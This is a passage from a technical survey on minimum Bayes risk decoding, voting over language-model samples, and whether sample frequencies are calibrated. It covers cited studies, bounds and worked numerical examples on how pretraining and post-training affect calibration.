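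Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, measured the effect on English-to-German translation with M2M100, a small translation model, and 256 candidates per sentence. Choosing by COMET raised the COMET score by 8.0 points and lowered BLEU by 0.5. In one example, choosing by chrF produced "postponieren", an odd borrowing from English, while the ordinary translation used the normal German verb, "verschieben". As a remedy, they treat the table of pairwise scores as a noisy signal and keep only its strongest patterns before choosing.

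BLEU is crude, and two other neural metrics rose in the same test, so a drop in BLEU does not prove that the translations got worse. Human ratings are better evidence. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro. People then marked the errors in the chosen translations for 400 passages in each of six language pairs. Choosing by a single metric generally did no better than greedy decoding. In a few cases, such as Chinese to English with MetricX, it did significantly worse, even though other neural metrics scored some of those translations as significantly better. Neural metrics share biases, so evaluating with a different metric from the one used for choosing does not remove the problem.

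Kovacs and colleagues give an example of a wrong consensus in free text. In the Chinese source, a customer reports that a seller had not shipped an order yet but could do so that afternoon. MBR with MetricX chose a fluent English translation in which the seller did not have the item in stock. They suggest that this happens because MetricX compares each candidate with the other samples and not with the source, so a fluent error that many samples share scores well.

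The best system ranked the 128 candidates by each of several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Raters scored it significantly above greedy decoding overall, and it came first in five of the six language pairs. Combining metrics helped, probably because different metrics give high scores to different bad translations. Earlier human evaluations had also found gains from a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues think those gains came mostly from fluency, which newer models already have, although their own study used only one rater per translation.

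### What more samples guarantee

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, proved a bound on how far MBR can fall short. They define the ideal output as the one with the highest expected utility when the reference is a text that a human might write. Regret is the difference in that utility between the ideal output and the one MBR returns. With n samples, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

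Regret ≤ 3√(ln(1/δ)/n) + (36/n)√(d ln d) + 2W

The theorem assumes that the same samples serve as both candidates and evidence. It also assumes that the utility of a pair of texts is the inner product of their embeddings, which are lists of d numbers that represent the texts, with d at least 4. Some common metrics meet this condition, but COMET and MetricX do not. The theorem also makes the weak assumption that similar references yield similar utilities.

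The first two terms come from sampling error. For large n, the first dominates and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. W is the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution and the human one, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move between texts to turn one distribution into the other, with similar texts counted as close together. W does not depend on n. It plays the same role here as the share of questions with a wrong modal answer in the analysis of voting. If the metric only approximates the true utility, a related bound includes a term for that error, which more samples don't reduce either.

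The theorem is better at explaining how the output improves than at guaranteeing a particular result. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. With d = 768, a common embedding size, the middle term alone stays above 1 until n passes about 2,570, whereas practical systems draw tens or hundreds of samples. The bound also measures distance from what people write, even when what they write is false. A model that reproduced human text perfectly would have W = 0, and if most people wrote that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the ideal output by this standard could well be "Sydney".

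### Changing the weights, the answer space or the votes

Samples from one model reflect a single setting of its weights, the numbers fixed in training, though many settings may fit the training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over the weights, draw several models from it and pool their outputs before calculating risk. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B to translate English into German and held the number of pairwise comparisons constant. BLEU was 19.7 with one model, 20.9 with four models drawn around a single training run, and 21.2 with four separately trained models. When they trained smaller models from scratch, drawing models around one run gave almost no improvement for the same amount of computation, while separate runs still helped. The gains were larger when the models' outputs were more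 diverse.

In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) change the set of possible replies instead. They convert each sample into a structured object, such as a number, a set or a graph, and calculate the best object directly, even if no sample contains it. The mean of 16.3 above is an answer of this kind. For questions with several right answers, the loss counts the items that are wrongly included or left out, and the best set contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples. If one sample names the Pacific, another the Atlantic and a third the Indian Ocean, the best set is empty, which amounts to declining to answer.

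On such questions, with 20 samples from Gemma 3 4B, this method's answers had an average of 0.73 wrong or missing items, compared with 0.84 for the best single sample by the same loss and 0.93 for greedy decoding. On F1, another measure of set overlap, the method scored 0.576, the best single sample 0.570 and greedy decoding 0.556. The improvement was clearest on the loss that the method minimises. On TriviaQA, where each question has one answer and the method reduces to a majority vote, it did no better than greedy decoding with the same model.

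The calculation can also use outside information, such as scores from a reward model, a second model trained to judge answers. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple method that multiplies each vote by the reward model's score. If the answer 10 scores 0.5 and the answer 20 scores 0.9, the weighted votes in the earlier example are 0.20 and 0.27, so 20 wins even under exact matching. The paper's own method reweights the samples so that, as the number of samples grows, the choice approaches the MBR choice under a distribution that combines the model's probabilities with the rewards. With a perfect reward model, this method would always eventually choose the right answer, provided that the model being sampled sometimes produces it.

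The lowest risk among the possible replies can also measure uncertainty, as one minus the agreement rate does for a vote. In tests by Tomov and colleagues, it predicted answer quality better than existing measures on four of five kinds of task, all except questions with a single answer. They also prove that when a question has one right answer, this minimum risk can't exceed the average distance between the model's samples and the truth. In the numerical example, the minimum under absolute error is 4.3, so a random sample misses the truth by at least 4.3 on average, whatever the truth is. But a low minimum risk doesn't guarantee that the samples are close to the truth. A model that always answers 10 has a minimum risk of zero, however far the truth is from 10.

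## When a model's own distribution can serve as a prior

Majority voting and MBR both treat the share of samples that give an answer as the probability that the answer is right. This uses the model's distribution as a prior, the probability assigned to a claim before seeing further evidence. Three reasons might justify this. The distribution may approximate what informed people would write. It may express the model's beliefs, and under decision theory, agents should act on their beliefs. Or it may have matched the frequency of right answers on similar questions in the past. Only the third reason justifies acting on the distribution, and only for some decisions.

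### What informed people would write

A language model is first trained to predict text, most of it written by people. If many well-informed people answered a question and the model reproduced the spread of their answers, sampling the model would be like polling them. Ichihara and colleagues, whose theorem compares a model's distribution with the human one, also analyse a simple model that stores a set D of texts written by people and returns one at random. Their bound on the loss from the mismatch between this model and the human distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/√|D|, so enough data would remove the mismatch. But the analysis holds the prompt fixed, so D has to contain many human answers to that one prompt, and few questions have been answered that many times.

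Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can then move a model away from human text. Scientific reviewers often disagree about the score a paper deserves, but *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* reports that Qwen3-14B put nearly all its probability on a single score when asked to predict review scores without examples.

Even a model that perfectly reproduced the distribution of human text would not give the probability that a claim is true. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Baan, Daheim and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes probability as the frequency of an event over many repetitions, such as asking people the same question again and again, from probability as an agent's degree of belief, or credence. Training on text teaches a model to match frequencies, and people's answers vary for many reasons besides doubt about a fact. People may read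 an ambiguous sentence differently ("I have a date" could refer to a fruit or an appointment), express the same thought in different words, or disagree about values. If a model answers yes to "Should we have guns at home?" in 60% of its samples, that does not make yes 60% likely to be true.

An answer's frequency can also differ from the credence it deserves on plain factual questions. Suppose 70% of the people who name Australia's capital in writing say Canberra and 30% say Sydney. A model that matched these frequencies would give Canberra a probability of 0.7, although anyone who has checked an atlas should be almost certain of it. An answer's frequency among writers may well be evidence that it is true, but only a comparison with the facts can show how strong that evidence is.

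### The cost of acting on the wrong distribution

A weaker version of the argument requires only that the model's distribution be close to the right one. To see how much this guarantees, let q be the model's distribution over possible right answers, let p be the distribution we would ideally use, and suppose losses range from 0 to a maximum of M. The total variation distance (TV) between p and q is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It equals the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

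1. Replacing q with p changes the expected loss of any given reply by at most M × TV. In the worst case, all the probability that moves goes from outcomes with no loss to outcomes with the maximum loss.
2. Let a be the best reply under q and b the best reply under p. Under q, the expected loss of a is no higher than that of b.
3. Moving from q to p can raise the expected loss of a by at most M × TV and lower that of b by at most M × TV.

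Therefore

extra expected loss from acting on q instead of p ≤ 2 × M × TV

This bound can be nearly exact. Suppose that q gives two answers probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, p gives them 0.41 and 0.59, and the loss for a wrong answer is 1. The TV is 0.10, so the bound is 0.20. Acting on q means choosing the first answer, which is wrong 59% of the time under p, while the second is wrong 41% of the time. The extra loss is therefore 0.18. The 2W term in the theorem by Ichihara and colleagues reduces to this bound if any two different texts are the same distance, M, apart.

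The bound is useful if p is a spread of acceptable translations and the model comes close to matching it. It is much less useful for a question with one right answer, where p puts all its probability on the truth and the TV is one minus the model's probability for the truth. If the model gives the truth 0.95, the bound is 0.1 × M. At 0.5 the bound is M, which is the largest possible loss, and at 0.3 it is 1.4 × M. The bound is therefore informative only if the model gives the truth more than half its probability, which users can't check without knowing the answer.

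### The distribution as a belief

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, offer a justification that does not depend on the model's resemblance to people. They treat the model's distribution as a subjective belief about the correct response and choose the reply with the highest expected utility under it. Even if the model does not reason in a strictly Bayesian way, this makes sense when its distribution is the best available description of the possible answers, because a user who rejected it would have to act on a worse one.

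This approach again measures uncertainty by the Bayes risk, which is the lowest expected loss of any available reply. Under squared error, the Bayes risk is the variance of the model's answers, and under logarithmic loss it is their entropy. The user's choice of loss therefore determines which differences between samples count as uncertainty. Wang and Holmes describe a model that always gives the same answer but supports it with different facts each time. Few of its replies imply one another, so the semantic entropy is high, as it would be if the answers themselves varied widely. If the loss compares only the answers, the Bayes risk is zero.

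A high Bayes risk can mean that the model lacks information or that there are many good replies. To separate the two, Wang and Holmes have the model generate more worked examples, add them to the prompt and measure how far the Bayes risk falls. They tested this on translation from English into Tamil and Kurdish, using prompts with four sample translations for most sentences and 128 for the most uncertain ones. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, choosing sentences for the longer prompt by the reducible part of the risk consistently beat choosing them at random. Choosing by the total Bayes risk did not always do so, because the total includes uncertainty that extra examples cannot remove.

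Both quantities come from the model's own distribution, so they can be wrong whenever it is. Wang and Holmes call a model calibrated if its expected loss matches the loss its replies actually incur. In the translation tests, the average gap between the two was 0.083 for GPT-4o, 0.104 for GPT-4o mini and 0.303 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. All three distributions could equally be called beliefs, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's is much less reliable for predicting the model's errors. Wang and Holmes warn that Bayes risk may do worse than cruder measures when a model is severely miscalibrated.

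Expected-utility theory covers how agents should act on their own beliefs, not whether a user should adopt a model's. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring to let the expert's opinions determine one's decisions. Such deference can be limited to certain questions. In the paper's example, we defer to a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. A user may likewise have good reason to defer to a model on arithmetic but not on medical dosages. That reason has to come from what the user knows about the model, not from the model's confidence alone.

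### Why every distribution recommends itself

Using the model's distribution to estimate its own accuracy does not provide such a reason, as Lewis (1971) explains in *Immodest Inductive Methods*. An inductive method is a systematic way of turning evidence into degrees of belief. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by its own estimates, it is at least as accurate as any rival. He compares choosing a method by its own estimates to choosing between consumer magazines that each rank consumer magazines. A reader would need to know which magazine to read before using its ranking to choose one.

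Lewis argues that it is reasonable to trust a method only if it is immodest, because otherwise, by its own estimates, another method would be better. But being immodest is not enough to make a method trustworthy. He borrows the example of a fortune-teller who checks whether her crystal ball is reliable by looking into it, and sees the answer "Yes".

Even a plainly bad method can recommend itself. Lewis studied a family of methods developed by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. They estimate the frequency of each kind of thing by adding λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds, to the real ones. By one common measure of accuracy, exactly one of these methods is immodest for any given sample. If the sample contains a single object, or several of the same kind, that method is λ = 0, which makes one certain that the next object will be of that kind too. Lewis thought this absurd and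 preferred to blame the measure of accuracy.

Modern work on scoring forecasts makes self-recommendation automatic. A scoring rule assigns a score to a probability once the truth is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) calls a rule strictly proper if the expected score, calculated with any coherent distribution (one that obeys the laws of probability), is highest for that distribution and no other. The best-known example penalises a probability by the square of its distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If someone's credence in a claim is c, the expected penalty for announcing x is

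c(1 − c) + (x − c)²

which is lowest when x equals c.

Suppose that one model gives "Canberra is the capital" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Under the first model's distribution, the expected penalty is 0.09 for the first model and 0.73 for the second. Under the second model's distribution, the figures are reversed. Each model has the lower expected penalty under its own distribution, by the same margin. But the claim is true, so the actual penalties are 0.01 for the first model and 0.81 for the second.

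The philosopher James Joyce argued that any acceptable measure of accuracy must be strictly proper. His reason was that every coherent distribution is the only rational response to some possible body of evidence, and someone who holds it on that evidence could not regard an alternative as equally good. Alan Hájek criticised the argument and Richard Pettigrew defended it. If Joyce is right, self-recommendation is a minimum standard that every coherent distribution meets, so it cannot help to choose among them. Scoring can still rule out incoherent probabilities, which break the laws of probability. If the scoring rule is continuous and strictly proper, every incoherent set has a coherent alternative that scores better however the facts turn out. But the sampling probabilities of all the possible answers to one prompt automatically add up to one, so a model passes this test even if it is wrong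 about everything.

Looking at decisions instead of scores does not help. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) shows that, for any decision with bounded payoffs, the payoff from acting on a forecast as if it were true is itself a proper score. Acting on the model's own distribution therefore always has the highest expected payoff when that same distribution is used to calculate the expectation.

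Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, reaches a similar conclusion about calibration. He imagines a forecaster who each day states a median for the next day's maximum temperature, a value he thinks the temperature is equally likely to exceed or not. Over many days, the temperature exceeds the median 80% of the time. The forecaster should suspect his method, but by his own probabilities each day was an independent toss of a fair coin, so the record was just extraordinary luck. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. He regarded this as a serious problem for the theory of coherence. A forecaster's expectation of being calibrated is therefore no evidence of calibration.

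### What a calibrated record justifies

Calibration describes how a model's probabilities compare with outcomes, so measuring it requires checking them against the right answers. Using calibration to justify treating a model's distribution as a prior does not require the model to have beliefs or to resemble human writers. A model is fully calibrated on a class of questions if, among all the questions to which it gives a particular distribution v, the right answers occur with the frequencies in v. For example, among all the questions where such a model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A is right on 60%, B on 30% and C on 10%.

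In that case, acting on the model's distribution is the best anyone can do without other information. Within the group, the average loss from any reply equals its expected loss under v, so the reply with the lowest expected loss under v is also the best on average. A rule that uses only the model's distribution can't distinguish between the questions in the group, so it can't improve on that reply. The same holds for every other group, and therefore for the whole class. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) gives a similar proof that works for any loss function.

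The guarantee holds on average over the class. Suppose that, among answers with an agreement rate of 0.8, 90% are to ordinary questions and are right 85% of the time, while 10% are to traps and are right 35% of the time. Together they are right 80% of the time, so the agreement rate is calibrated on the mixture, but it is far too high for a user whose questions are mostly traps. A rule that used the questions as well as the distribution might identify some of the traps and do better.

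Full calibration is also very hard to establish. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, note that the data needed to calibrate a forecaster without harming its accuracy grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Most researchers therefore test only whether the top answer's probability is calibrated. The usual ECE for majority votes measures this weaker property, called confidence calibration.

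Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that confidence calibration is equivalent to accurate loss estimates for one family of decisions, in which someone either gives an answer or says "I don't know". The loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for "I don't know". Confidence calibration therefore justifies using the probability of the top answer to decide whether to give that answer, but not making decisions that depend on how the remaining probability is divided.

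For example, suppose a model gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for each patient in a group, of whom 60% have A and 40% have C. The model is confidence-calibrated, because its top answer is right 60% of the time. A doctor has to choose between a drug that treats A and B and another that treats A and C. According to the model, the first drug works for every patient and the second for 60% of them, but the reverse is true.

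This matters for MBR, which usually relies on the whole distribution. In the earlier numerical example, a model answered 10, 20 or 21 with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the best reply under absolute error was 20. Suppose a record shows that the model's top answers are right 40% of the time when it gives them probability 0.4. The case for 20 also requires the truth to be near 20 in most of the other cases. If the truth is 0 in all of those cases, replying 20 gives an average error of 16, while replying 10 gives 6.

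Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise called decision calibration, which requires the model's estimates of average loss to be accurate for a chosen set of loss functions and the decision rules they lead to. If the number of possible actions is limited, the data needed no longer grows exponentially. In their tests on skin lesion photographs and ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, adjusting a model's probabilities this way led to better decisions than existing methods did.

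Kiyani and colleagues ask what a cautious person should do with a forecast that is only partly calibrated. Under their rule, the person chooses the policy with the best worst case across all patterns of outcomes that are consistent with the calibration guarantee. If there is no guarantee, the person ignores the forecast and takes the safest action. If the forecast has decision calibration for the person's own losses, they act on it as if it were correct. Under weaker guarantees, they act on a more pessimistic version of the forecast. On two datasets, the rule did better than taking the forecasts at face value when conditions changed in ways that preserved the guarantee, and only slightly worse when conditions did not change.

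### When to answer and when to decline

Whether to answer at all is the kind of decision that confidence calibration supports. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and declining to answer scores 0. If the answer is right with probability c, the expected score is

c − 4(1 − c) = 5c − 4

so answering pays only if c is above 0.8. The Stanford Encyclopedia derives the general threshold, W/(R + W), where R is the gain from being right and W is the loss from being wrong. (It applies the formula to the question of when to believe a claim.) The threshold depends on the stakes. With a probability of 0.65, answering pays if the scores are +2 and −3, but not if they are +1 and −2.

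Suppose a system answers whenever the agreement rate is just above 0.8, but answers at this level are right only half the time. By the model's distribution, answering is slightly better than declining, but the actual expected score is 0.5 − 4 × 0.5 = −1.5 per question. This loss is the gap between confidence and accuracy, 0.3, multiplied by the five-point difference between a right and a wrong answer. According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), the ECE gives an upper bound on what a decision-maker loses by trusting a model's probabilities whenever payoffs are bounded, though the bound is loose.

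Relabelling corrects the error. Dawid notes that people often suggest this for badly calibrated weather forecasts. Here, the user should read an agreement rate of 0.8 as a probability of 0.5 and decline. If no level of agreement corresponds to an accuracy above 80%, the best policy under these scores is to decline every time.

### Updating on a check

A bad prior also distorts what people conclude from later evidence. Suppose the model answers A with an agreement rate of 0.8, and a separate check rejects 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A rejection is then six times as likely if A is wrong as if A is right, so it divides the odds that A is right by six.

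| Prior probability of A | Odds before the check | Odds after a rejection | Probability after a rejection | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (agreement rate) | 4 to 1 | 4 to 6 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 (recalibrated) | 1 to 1 | 1 to 6 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

If answers with this agreement rate are right half the time, and the check's error rates are the same for these answers as for others, then the lower row is correct. The upper row is wrong even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly to an accurate check. This error can change the user's decision. Under the +1 and −4 scoring, a user who starts from 0.8 will answer after a pass, expecting to gain 0.5 points. Answering actually loses 0.54 points on average, so declining would be better.

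### Why more samples are not fresh evidence

A user might think that more samples from the same prompt can update the prior, as a check can. Suppose that eight of ten samples give the answer A, the user takes 0.8 as the prior, and eight of the next ten samples also give A. The user might treat each new sample as independent evidence, four times as likely to give A if A is true as if it is false. With six more new samples for A than against it, the odds of A would rise by a factor of 4⁶, or 4,096, and its probability would pass 99.99%.

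This counts the same evidence twice. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. For a fixed model and prompt, the chance that a sampled answer is A is a fixed number, q(A). The sampling program draws at random from the model's probabilities and uses no other information about whether A is true. So once we know q(A), the next answer is as likely to be A if A is true as if it is false, and by Bayes' rule, seeing it does not change the probability that A is true. q(A) already reflects any connection that training created between the model's answers and the truth.

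Users have to estimate q(A), and more samples improve the estimate, which lets users identify more precisely which part of the model's track record applies. If 100 samples show that q(A) is nearer 0.6, and answers at that level have been right 30% of the time, the user should lower the probability of A to about 0.3. Samples matter only because they improve this estimate, so if the model's answers are right half the time at every level of agreement, no number of samples should move the user from 0.5.

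Evidence is fresh only if it still depends on whether A is true once we know q(A). The result of a calculation or a search of reliable documents can meet this condition. Asking the same model to review its answer under a new prompt might also meet it. To test this, one could take questions with known answers where the agreement rate was about 0.8, and compare how often the review rejects right and wrong answers. If it rejects both equally often, its verdict should not change the probability that A is true.

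## Why sample frequencies are calibrated in some models and not in others

The most developed explanation of why calibration differs between models concerns training. Learning to predict text tends to make the frequency of an answer across samples match the probability that it is correct, at least when the model answers directly. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning can undo this match.

Evidence that text prediction has this effect came first from multiple-choice tests. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) tested base models (models trained only to predict text) with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. It compared the probability a model gave each lettered option with how often that option was right. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests, and calibration generally improved with size and with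 worked examples in the prompt. Calibration also depended on format, as replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both it and accuracy worse. The researchers thought the prompt had to list the options for good calibration, because otherwise the probability of one answer would be split between wordings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

Grouping samples by meaning removes that obstacle. Nakkiran and colleagues did this for open-ended questions and used the agreement rate as the confidence score. They found that base models are usually calibrated on this measure too, although nobody trained them to be, and proposed a reason.

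### How predicting text can calibrate a model

A base model might have an agreement rate of 0.7 on a large set of questions, while its most common answer is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every string that expresses the most common answer by 9/14 (about 0.64), then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to one, lowers the agreement rate to 0.6.

This change also lowers the model's training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct text. On the 60% of questions where the most common answer is right, the loss rises by ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.154. On the other 40%, the probability of the right answer grows by a third, so the loss falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288. The average change is

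0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 = −0.023

Training is meant to reduce this loss, so it should make such an easy improvement. The same argument applies to an underconfident model, with a factor above one. If the model were right on 70% of the questions, any such change would raise the loss.

Logarithmic loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so when text is sampled from a model, that model has a lower expected loss on it than any model with a different distribution. Training avoids this circularity by scoring the model on text it did not write.

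### The proved step and the conjectured ones

Nakkiran and colleagues proved that, for any rule that groups answers, a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no reweighting of this kind can lower its loss on them. The reweighting may depend on the agreement rate but must scale every string in the largest group by the same factor. They also proved that if such a reweighting can lower the loss only slightly, the calibration error is small. The possible reduction in loss shrinks roughly with the square of the error, so halving the gap in the example from ten points to five cuts the reduction to about a quarter. Training therefore pushes only weakly against small errors.

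The rest is conjecture, with partial support. One assumption is that base models have already made every improvement that is easy for them to learn. Błasiok and colleagues proposed this in earlier work and proved a related result for simpler networks, but there is no proof for large language models.

The other assumption is that the reweighting is easy to learn if the model can predict its own distribution of answers before it starts to write. This matters because the reweighting applies to whole answers, while a model can only adjust one token at a time. To carry it out, the model has to change each token's probability as follows, and then rescale:

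new probability ∝ old probability × (1 + (f − 1) × g)

Here f is the factor for the whole answer, 9/14 in the example, and g is the chance that the finished answer will fall in the largest group if this token comes next. Suppose the most common answer is Canberra. If the first token is "Canberra", g is 1 and the multiplier is 0.64. If it is "Sydney", g is 0 and the probability stays the same before rescaling. If it is "The", which leaves the answer open, g is 0.7 and the multiplier is 0.75. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit can do this arithmetic given the values of g. A model able to compute g could therefore represent the reweighting, but the proof doesn't show that training would find it.

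To compute g, a model only has to predict its own answer, whether or not that answer is right. It can plausibly do this when asked for the capital of Australia. This is much less plausible for a long arithmetic problem, where the model usually can't predict its final number until it has written out the steps. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect calibration when a model needs a chain of thought to reach its answer.

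It also applies only to samples drawn at temperature 1, because training scores the unsharpened distribution. It covers only the probability of the most common answer, because the reweightings needed for full calibration are too numerous to learn. At best, it therefore supports decisions about whether to answer, but not minimum Bayes risk decoding.

Most importantly, training fits the model to text, whether or not the text is true. The theory therefore predicts accurate confidence only on questions whose correct answers resemble the answers likely to appear in the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues say it does not cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues did find good calibration on TruthfulQA, but their models could see the answer options. A model that is calibrated on a large mixture of questions may also be miscalibrated on some subsets.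 The theory predicts calibration on a subset if the model can both predict its own answers and recognise that a question belongs to the subset, which it cannot do for trick questions that look like ordinary ones.

### What the tests found

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2, and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, a chain of thought. They drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 and measured calibration with a smoothed version of the ECE.

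| Model and answer style | Does the theory predict calibration? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base, word or sentence | Yes | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | No | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, word or sentence | No | Often miscalibrated, usually overconfident |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

On OpenMathInstruct-2, the base versions of Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of 0.02 to 0.03 when they answered directly and 0.20 to 0.23 when they used a chain of thought. The post-trained versions had errors of 0.49 to 0.95 when they answered directly and 0.10 to 0.15 when they used a chain of thought. For the error to reach 0.95, a model must give nearly the same answer every time and almost always be wrong, so a problem with the answer format may have contributed to the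 highest figures.

A model is underconfident when its voted answers are right more often than its agreement rate would predict. On GSM8K, the most common answer from a base model using chain of thought is almost always right, but it often has only a modest share of the samples. Slips in individual chains lower the agreement rate but rarely change which answer wins the vote. Longer chains may lower agreement further. According to *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025), models learn to continue real text but must continue their own text when they generate, so errors accumulate and the randomness per token grows.

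Model size made little difference to calibration. Among base models that answered directly, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of lettered options, a format that small models may have trouble with.

To test the role of forecasting directly, Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a small add-on to each of five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to give immediately the final answer the model would have reached in its usual style. On GSM8K, the models whose answers were easier to forecast were also better calibrated. This fits the theory, but the 15 combinations of model and style are not strong evidence for it. Nearly all the hard-to-forecast cases were chains of thought, so the correlation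 largely repeats the difference between reasoning and answering directly. The one exception is more informative, because the smallest model was both hard to forecast and poorly calibrated when it answered in sentences.

The forecasting test doesn't require knowing the right answers, so it could in principle indicate poor calibration before any answers are graded. But it applies only to base models, and most people use post-trained models, which often reason before answering. The theory does not predict that these models will be calibrated.

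### What post-training changes

Reinforcement learning replaces the text-prediction loss with a reward, and rewards generally favour always giving the best answer. Suppose answer A is right on 60% of a group of similar questions, answer B is right on the other 40%, and each right answer scores one point. A model that gives A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time is calibrated and scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average. A model that always gives A scores 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the agreement rate towards 100%, while A is still right on 60% of the questions.

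Supervised fine-tuning is a form of post-training that uses the same loss as pretraining, applied to example replies, so the theory still applies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the model to favour the preferred reply in each of many pairs. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. Because all three share a base model, this comparison isolates the effect of training better than comparing unrelated models would, but it covers only one model family.

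Earlier results on multiple-choice questions are similar. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's probabilities were less well calibrated after post-training, even though post-training improved its performance on measures of factuality.

Miscalibration caused by training is sometimes easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people are likely to prefer. The model appeared badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that temperature lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.76, and the same option remains more likely. The correction works if training has sharpened the distribution by a similar amount on most questions. Kadavath and colleagues described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive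 reinforcement learning might cause distortions that temperature can't fix.

Miscalibration is harder to correct for sampled answers, because a higher temperature affects every token and can disrupt the reasoning. Even so, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) recommends adjusting the temperature of individual tokens to calibrate confidence over grouped answers, which takes little compute.

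Overconfident agreement scores can still rank answers well. The 2024 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues on semantic entropy are evidence of this because all the models in the main tests had been post-trained. They tested six chat or instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, four factual and one mathematical, with ten samples per question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, with a range of 0.78 to 0.81 across model families and sizes. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave 0.70, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations gave 0.69.

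The classifier could in theory detect errors that a model repeats in every sample, which semantic entropy can't. Since it still did worse than semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues suggested that errors that vary from sample to sample were a major category at the time. The comparison is only indirect evidence, because the classifier may have been weak. The share of these errors may also have changed in later models, especially if reinforcement learning makes them repeat their wrong answers more often.

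Farquhar and colleagues extended the method to longer text. They had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people and broke these into 150 factual claims. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote questions that the claim would answer, then answered each question three more times. Measuring the variation among the answers detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

### Do explanations help or harm?

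Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, concluded that explanations improve calibration, especially in larger models, which seems to contradict the finding that chains of thought disturb it. They tested eleven models on nine reasoning datasets, comparing direct answers with four kinds of written reasoning, two of which used computer code. The models included base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B, three sizes of LLaMA, Codex, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. They drew 40 samples per question at temperature 0.4. Explanations clearly improved calibration for LLaMA 13B and 70B, the OpenAI models and both versions of Mistral, but not for LLaMA 7B or OLMo.

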